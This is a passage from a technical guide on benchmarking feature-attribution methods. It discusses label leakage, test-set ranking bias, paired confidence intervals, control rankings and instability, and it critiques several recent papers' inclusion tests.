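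Jethani and colleagues use the term "distribution-aware" for methods designed to achieve a small divergence. Their SHAP-KL method computes Shapley values for the divergence instead of for the probability of one class. Their FastSHAP-KL method adapts FastSHAP in the same way.

#### Results on medical data

They tested ten methods on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), photographs of the retina and hospital discharge notes. On all three datasets, many of the methods that explain one class did better with some of the features than the surrogate did with all of them, when those methods used the true label. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL exceeded the surrogate's all-feature performance only a few times, and by small amounts. The second lemma rules out leakage as the cause, so these excesses must come from errors in the surrogate. The other methods' excesses were larger,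 which suggests that leakage caused most of them.

The next table gives the iAUC of six methods when the class-specific ones explained the predicted class instead.

| Method | Electrocardiograms | Retinal photographs | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
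| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | Not tested |

SHAP-S and FastSHAP are the class-specific counterparts of SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL. The KL versions were clearly better on electrocardiograms, and FastSHAP-KL was far better than FastSHAP on retinal photographs. SHAP-KL's lead on the photographs was within the margin of error, and both KL versions scored slightly worse on the notes. The theory describes the best possible ranking, which none of these methods searches for directly. Puli and colleagues also cite the retinal experiment as a case where surrogate errors made small sets of features score better than the full input.

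### Features that push a number up or down

Regression has no classes to choose between, but a ranking can still favour features that push the estimate in one direction. In the earlier example, a garden adds $50,000 and a motorway subtracts $50,000, so the full model estimates $300,000. Suppose that half of such houses sell for $350,000 and half for $250,000, for reasons that no feature captures.

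| Ranking at k = 1 | Predictions | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| All features, for comparison | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| Always keeps what pushes the price up | $350,000 | $70,700 |
| Keeps what pushes towards the sale price | $350,000 or $250,000 | $0 |

Suppose a test keeps only one of two features for each house, its garden or the nearby motorway. Always keeping the garden makes the model's price predictions too high. Using each house's sale price to decide which feature to keep gives perfect predictions, but nobody could make them before the sale. Attributions that explain the model's loss on each house could reveal the price in this way by accident, because the loss is calculated from the sale price.

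### Checking for leakage

The simplest precaution is to rank a test case's features without using its true label. For a classifier, the tester can explain the predicted class or use a method that considers all the classes. Explaining the same class for every case is also safe, and it suits questions such as which parts of a molecule help it kill bacteria.

A horizontal line marking the full-input error makes a published inclusion curve easier to interpret. If a retained set has clearly lower error than this line, either the ranking used the label or the predictor handles full inputs badly. The earlier check of the surrogate on full inputs helps distinguish the two.

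The mask-only check is also easy to run on tabular data. Replace every retained value with 1 and every dropped value with 0, train a model to predict the label from this table, and measure its error on new cases. If it does much better than always predicting the average label, a retrained model could be learning from the mask. The examples above show what each check can find:

| Problem | Compare with the full input | Predict from the mask alone | Use a random-mask surrogate |
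|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking uses the true label ("denies") | Can expose it | Can expose it | Doesn't prevent it |
| Position reveals the class (cats and dogs) | Misses it | Exposes it | Prevents it |
| Choice hides a deciding feature (a, b and c) | Misses it | Misses it | Reduces its effect |

The mask-only check fails in the last row because the mask reveals only c, which doesn't predict the label without a or b. To catch this kind of leakage, the tester can train two models on the retained values, one with the explainer's own masks and one with random masks, and compare their errors on the same test cases. In that example the errors are 0.09 and 0.13, respectively. A gap can also arise because the surrogate trained on random masks has to handle many more feature sets, so the tester should repeat the comparison with a fixed set of features, which rules out leakage because the choice doesn't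 vary between cases.

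## Running a fair comparison and reading the result

The following protocol compares attribution methods on a regression task, such as predicting house prices. It uses global rankings and refitting, so the score is Inclusion MSE.

1. Split the rows at random into training and test rows, for example 80 to 20. Keep related rows, such as two sales of the same house, on the same side.
2. Train the model and compute every method's attributions on the training rows alone.
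3. For each method and each k, refit a model on the training rows using the top k features. Give every refit the same tuning budget, meaning the same candidate settings and the same way of choosing among them within the training rows.
4. Measure each refitted model's squared error on the test rows.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with new splits and new random seeds.
6. On each split, subtract one method's error from the other's. Report the average difference with an interval.

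Related rows also make a dataset effectively smaller than its row count. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 cases if the model has to work for new people.

The tuning budget matters because the best settings usually change with k. Settings chosen for 300 features may work badly for three and make every short list look worse than it is. The full model needs the same budget. *Illusion of Explainability* (Tahiliani, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to identify crops from satellite images taken in ten bands of light. The original network trained for 91 passes through the data, but every retrained network, including a new one with all ten bands, trained for 50.

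Measuring prediction recovery error instead means keeping the existing model and replacing the refits with a surrogate trained on that model's outputs. With local rankings, each test row also needs its own ranking, computed without that row's label.

### How ranking on test data biases the score

If you use the same rows to choose the features and to measure the error, the error comes out too low. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) credits Ambroise and McLachlan with showing this for gene data, where choosing genes using all the samples before estimating the error caused severe bias.

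Suppose a table has 100 houses and 1,000 columns of random numbers. By chance, the best column will have a correlation of about 0.33 with price. If we choose it using all 100 rows and split them into training and test rows afterwards, the correlation is present in both parts, so the column seems to explain about 11 percent of the variance in price. If we choose it using the training rows alone, the correlation disappears on the test rows.

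Ranking on the test rows and refitting on separate training rows causes a subtler bias. Take a feature with variance 1 and a true slope of b, and let c be the average product of the feature and the centred label over the test rows. With plenty of training data, the refitted model reduces the test error by about

$$2bc-b^2$$

For a feature chosen in advance, c equals b on average, so the reduction is b². But a ranking based on the test labels tends to put features with a high c at the top. Suppose the label has variance 1 and 50 independent features each have a slope of 0.1, so each really reduces the error by 0.01. With 100 test rows, the top feature has a c of about 0.325 and seems to reduce the error by 0.055, more than five times as much. Random columns gain nothing here because their slope on the training rows is close to zero.

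Tahiliani and colleagues computed their main ranking on the test images and acknowledged that this could only help the top-ranked bands. Those bands still did worse in the comparison, so the bias can't explain the result. *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) avoids the problem by ranking the features again within each training portion of the data.

### Putting an interval on the difference

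A harder test set, such as one with several mansions, raises every method's error, so two methods' errors tend to rise and fall together. If each method's error has a standard deviation of 0.40 across splits and the correlation between them is 0.98, the difference has a standard deviation of only 0.08. A paired comparison might therefore detect a difference that separate error bars would hide.

Twenty splits of one dataset aren't twenty independent experiments, though. As Baygin and colleagues note, scores from overlapping training sets are correlated, so their spread doesn't directly give an interval. A common correction calculates the standard error of the average difference as

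$$\mathrm{SE}=s\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and R is the number of splits. With 20 random 80/20 splits and s = 0.08, the standard error is 0.044, compared with 0.018 without the second term. If the average difference is 0.05, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14. Without the second term, it would run from 0.01 to 0.09 and make one method look clearly better.

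Repeating the comparison with new seeds can't replace repeating it with new data splits. In the crop experiment, the accuracy of the network with all ten bands varied about twice as much between test sets as between seeds.

A small number of runs also limits what a significance test can show. Tahiliani and colleagues compared two sets of five bands, with five training runs each. There are 252 ways to divide ten results into two groups of five, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. They got this value because every run with one set beat every run with the other. Correcting for six comparisons raised it to 0.048. With seven comparisons, even this most extreme possible result would have had a corrected p-value above 0.05.

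### Controls

A ranking's error means little without the errors of other rankings for comparison. Each control below should select its features using the training rows, just as the attribution methods do.

| Control | What beating or matching it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random order, averaged over many shuffles | Almost any k features would have done as well |
| Reversed order | The lowest-ranked features would have done as well |
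| Each feature's own correlation with the label | A simple calculation without a model would have done as well |
| Greedy forward selection | A simple search would have found a much better set |
| Exhaustive search, for few features | A much better set of that size exists |

In the three-feature example, sorting by correlation gives the same order as the Shapley values (1, 2, 3), so the Shapley values add nothing to the choice of features. If a ranking ties with its own reverse, that doesn't prove the ranking is bad, since the greedy order also ties with its reverse.

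Ten features have 1,023 non-empty subsets, so exhaustive search is feasible for small models. *TopoSHAP* (2026) reports training a network on all 64 subsets of six components, in 12 settings with three seeds each. A greedy search that removed one component at a time included the best subset among its candidates in four of five settings. The search used test performance to decide what to remove, so this result shows how well greedy search approximates exhaustive search, not how well either performs on new data.

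### The share of recoverable error removed

Raw errors are hard to compare across datasets because they depend on the label's units and noise. A normalised score avoids this:

$$R(S)=\frac{E(\varnothing)-E(S)}{E(\varnothing)-E(N)}$$

The denominator is how much the full set of features reduces the error, and R(S) is the share of that reduction that the retained set achieves. In the three-feature example, the full set reduces the error from 5.24 to 0. At k = 2, the set {1, 2} leaves an error of 1.44 and scores 3.80/5.24, or 72.5 percent. The set {1, 3} leaves an error of 0.19 and scores 96.4 percent.

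| Ranking | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 68.9% | 96.4% |
| Shapley | 68.9% | 72.5% |
| Leave-one-out | 27.5% | 96.4% |
| Average of all six orders | 55.1% | 88.4% |

A score of 72.5 percent is worse than the average for a random pair, which is 88.4 percent. Label noise adds the same amount to every error, so it doesn't change these scores, but it does change R², the share of total variance explained. With noise of variance 1, R² is 61 percent for {1, 2} and 81 percent for {1, 3}.

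The score becomes unstable when the features predict almost nothing, because the denominator is then close to zero. It is safer to average the errors over all splits before dividing, and to report the denominator. A score above 100 percent means the retained set did better than the full set.

### Choosing k and comparing curves

The intended use should determine k. A doctor who will read three reasons needs the result at k = 3, and the tester should fix that number before seeing any test errors. Otherwise the tester can easily pick the k at which a favoured method does best. If the intended use doesn't determine k, the tester can choose it by cross-validation within the training rows, as part of step 3.

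The area under the curve is suitable for comparing rankings when no particular k matters, but a long flat stretch can make a useful difference look small. If two rankings of 100 features differ only at the first ten values of k, the average difference over all 100 values is a tenth of the average over those ten. The tester can avoid this by computing the area only over values of k that someone might use, provided that they set the limit in advance.

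Curves can also cross, as the Shapley and leave-one-out curves do in the table above. Ranking the methods by area under the curve would give a single winner, even though each is better at different values of k. Paired intervals at each k show whether a crossing is more than noise.

### Rankings that change from run to run

Methods that estimate scores from random samples can rank features differently each time, even for the same model. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides a test that compares every feature in the top K with every feature outside it, and confirms the set only if all the comparisons are significant. It also gives algorithms that keep sampling until the set passes, using stricter tests to account for repeated checking. More sampling can remove this instability but not differences between trained models.

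Those differences can be large. *RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 7,129 gene measurements from 72 leukaemia samples. On three different splits, the models classified every test case correctly, but their top three genes differed. The paper proposes refitting the model on many resampled datasets and favouring features whose scores are consistently high. In a simulation with ten real signals among 1,000 features, a single SHAP run gave the strongest signal a score of zero, while the resampled ranking put it first.

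Combining many models makes more sense for choosing which genes to study than for explaining a loan refusal, because the applicant needs an explanation based on the model that produced the decision.

The crop experiment shows how much instability can affect an inclusion test. Tahiliani and colleagues trained the original network twice with the same code and seed. Small differences in the graphics processor's arithmetic led to two different networks, A and B, with nearly equal accuracy. Their top-five sets differed by one band. The table gives the accuracy of new networks trained on each set, measured by the overlap between each crop's predicted and true areas (1 is perfect).

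| Ranking | Top five bands | Bottom five bands |
|---|---|---|
| Network A, Shapley values | 0.889 | 0.905 |
| Network B, Shapley values | 0.905 | 0.898 |
| Network A, averaging magnitudes instead of signed values | 0.901 | 0.895 |

With all ten bands, the accuracy was 0.911. Anyone who tested only network A would conclude that Shapley values choose worse bands than the same ranking reversed, while testing only network B would lead to the opposite conclusion. Both differences were statistically significant. But the repeated training runs behind each figure (five in the first two rows, three in the last) all used the same ranking. They can show that one set of bands beat another, but not that one attribution method is better, so step 5 of the protocol repeats the attribution as well as the refit.

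The bands also measure much of the same information. Accuracy varied only slightly more across 20 random sets of five bands and the three named sets than it did between seeds, so this test has little power to distinguish rankings, whichever methods produced them.

### Diagnosing an odd result

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Flat curve | Most features can replace one another, or none predicts much | Compare the error with no features, one feature and all features |
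| Error below the full model's | The ranking used test rows or labels, or the full model overfits | Rank again on training rows only, and tune the full model again |
| Loss to random order | Near-copies at the top, the wrong sorting rule, or an unstable ranking | Look at correlations among the top features, sort both ways, and retrain |
| Winner changes with the filling method | One method fills gaps in the same way as the test, or the filled inputs are unrealistic | Inspect some filled rows, and repeat the test with a surrogate |

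In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) found the second symptom in a remove-and-retrain test of income prediction. Under four of the five attribution methods, accuracy rose from 81.5 percent with all the features to about 82 percent after the top 5 to 10 percent were removed. Katakam suggests that the retrained network switched to correlated substitutes, which could explain why accuracy didn't fall but not why it rose. Overfitting is a more likely explanation, since the network had 104 inputs and no dropout, a common safeguard against it.

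The crop experiment also shows the last symptom. Both Shapley values and occlusion, a leave-one-out method, set missing bands to zero. In a deletion test that also used zeros, Shapley values beat a random order by 0.171. That lead fell to 0.118 when the test used average values, and to 0.074 when it used bands from another image, where occlusion did better than Shapley values.

### What recent papers report and omit

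*Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* compares seven ranking methods on nine real datasets. For each method, the researchers kept the top 20 percent of features, tuned a random forest on them using 90 percent of the rows, and tested it on the other 10 percent. They used the same tuning grid for every method and also plotted the results as they added features one by one. They conclude that their Shapley method consistently does better, but it ties with a tree-based method on six of the nine datasets.

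The paper reports single figures without intervals, doesn't include a random feature order for comparison, and doesn't specify which rows were used to compute the rankings. Some of the leads could also depend on very few cases because the test sets are small. The sonar dataset has 208 rows, so a test set of one tenth has about 21 cases, and the method's lead of 0.95 to 0.90 over the tree-based method amounts to one case.

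For regression, the paper uses mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the true value. Always predicting zero scores exactly 1. On one dataset, the seven methods scored between 1.01 and 1.11, so none beat that trivial prediction. On another, three methods scored 0.01 and the other four scored at least 0.87. A gap that large probably comes from a single decisive feature, perhaps one closely related to the label, and the tester should identify it before treating the low error as evidence of a good ranking.

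In work on ranking stability, Xiang and colleagues refitted the same model with fixed settings on each method's top features, using the same data split for every method. One regression task was to predict longitude inside buildings from 520 wireless signals, and they report three measures of error. Their error bars show how much performance varies with the number of features, so they don't show whether the differences between methods are due to chance. Percentage error is a poor choice for longitude because its zero point is arbitrary. The comparison includes no random ordering of features, although resampling had already given them a good way to measure uncertainty in the rankings.

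Katakam ranked features on training rows, repeated everything with four seeds and concluded that no method was clearly best on two real datasets. That conclusion is sensible, since the methods differed by at most 0.010 in area. But the comparison didn't include a random order, so readers can't tell whether all five methods worked or none did. On the second dataset, on credit card defaults, the full network was right 77.4 percent of the time. About 78 percent of these customers did not default, so always predicting "no default" would do slightly better. Measured by accuracy, then, using all the features did not reduce error, which left no improvement for a ranking to recover.

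In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use local attributions. They ask studies to report the output being explained, what a missing feature means, the number of samples, the seeds and the variance. They also ask for at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. Keep-and-retrain qualifies as a measure of faithfulness. Reporting these items would resolve many of the ambiguities in published inclusion tests.

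The checklist has no item for the data split, the random order, the tuning budget or the choice of k. A study could therefore complete all ten items and still rank features on its test rows. One worked example, on a credit-risk model, reports "no sampling error" because the software computes the Shapley values exactly. That is true for the one trained model, but a second training run could change the ranking, as it did for the crop network.
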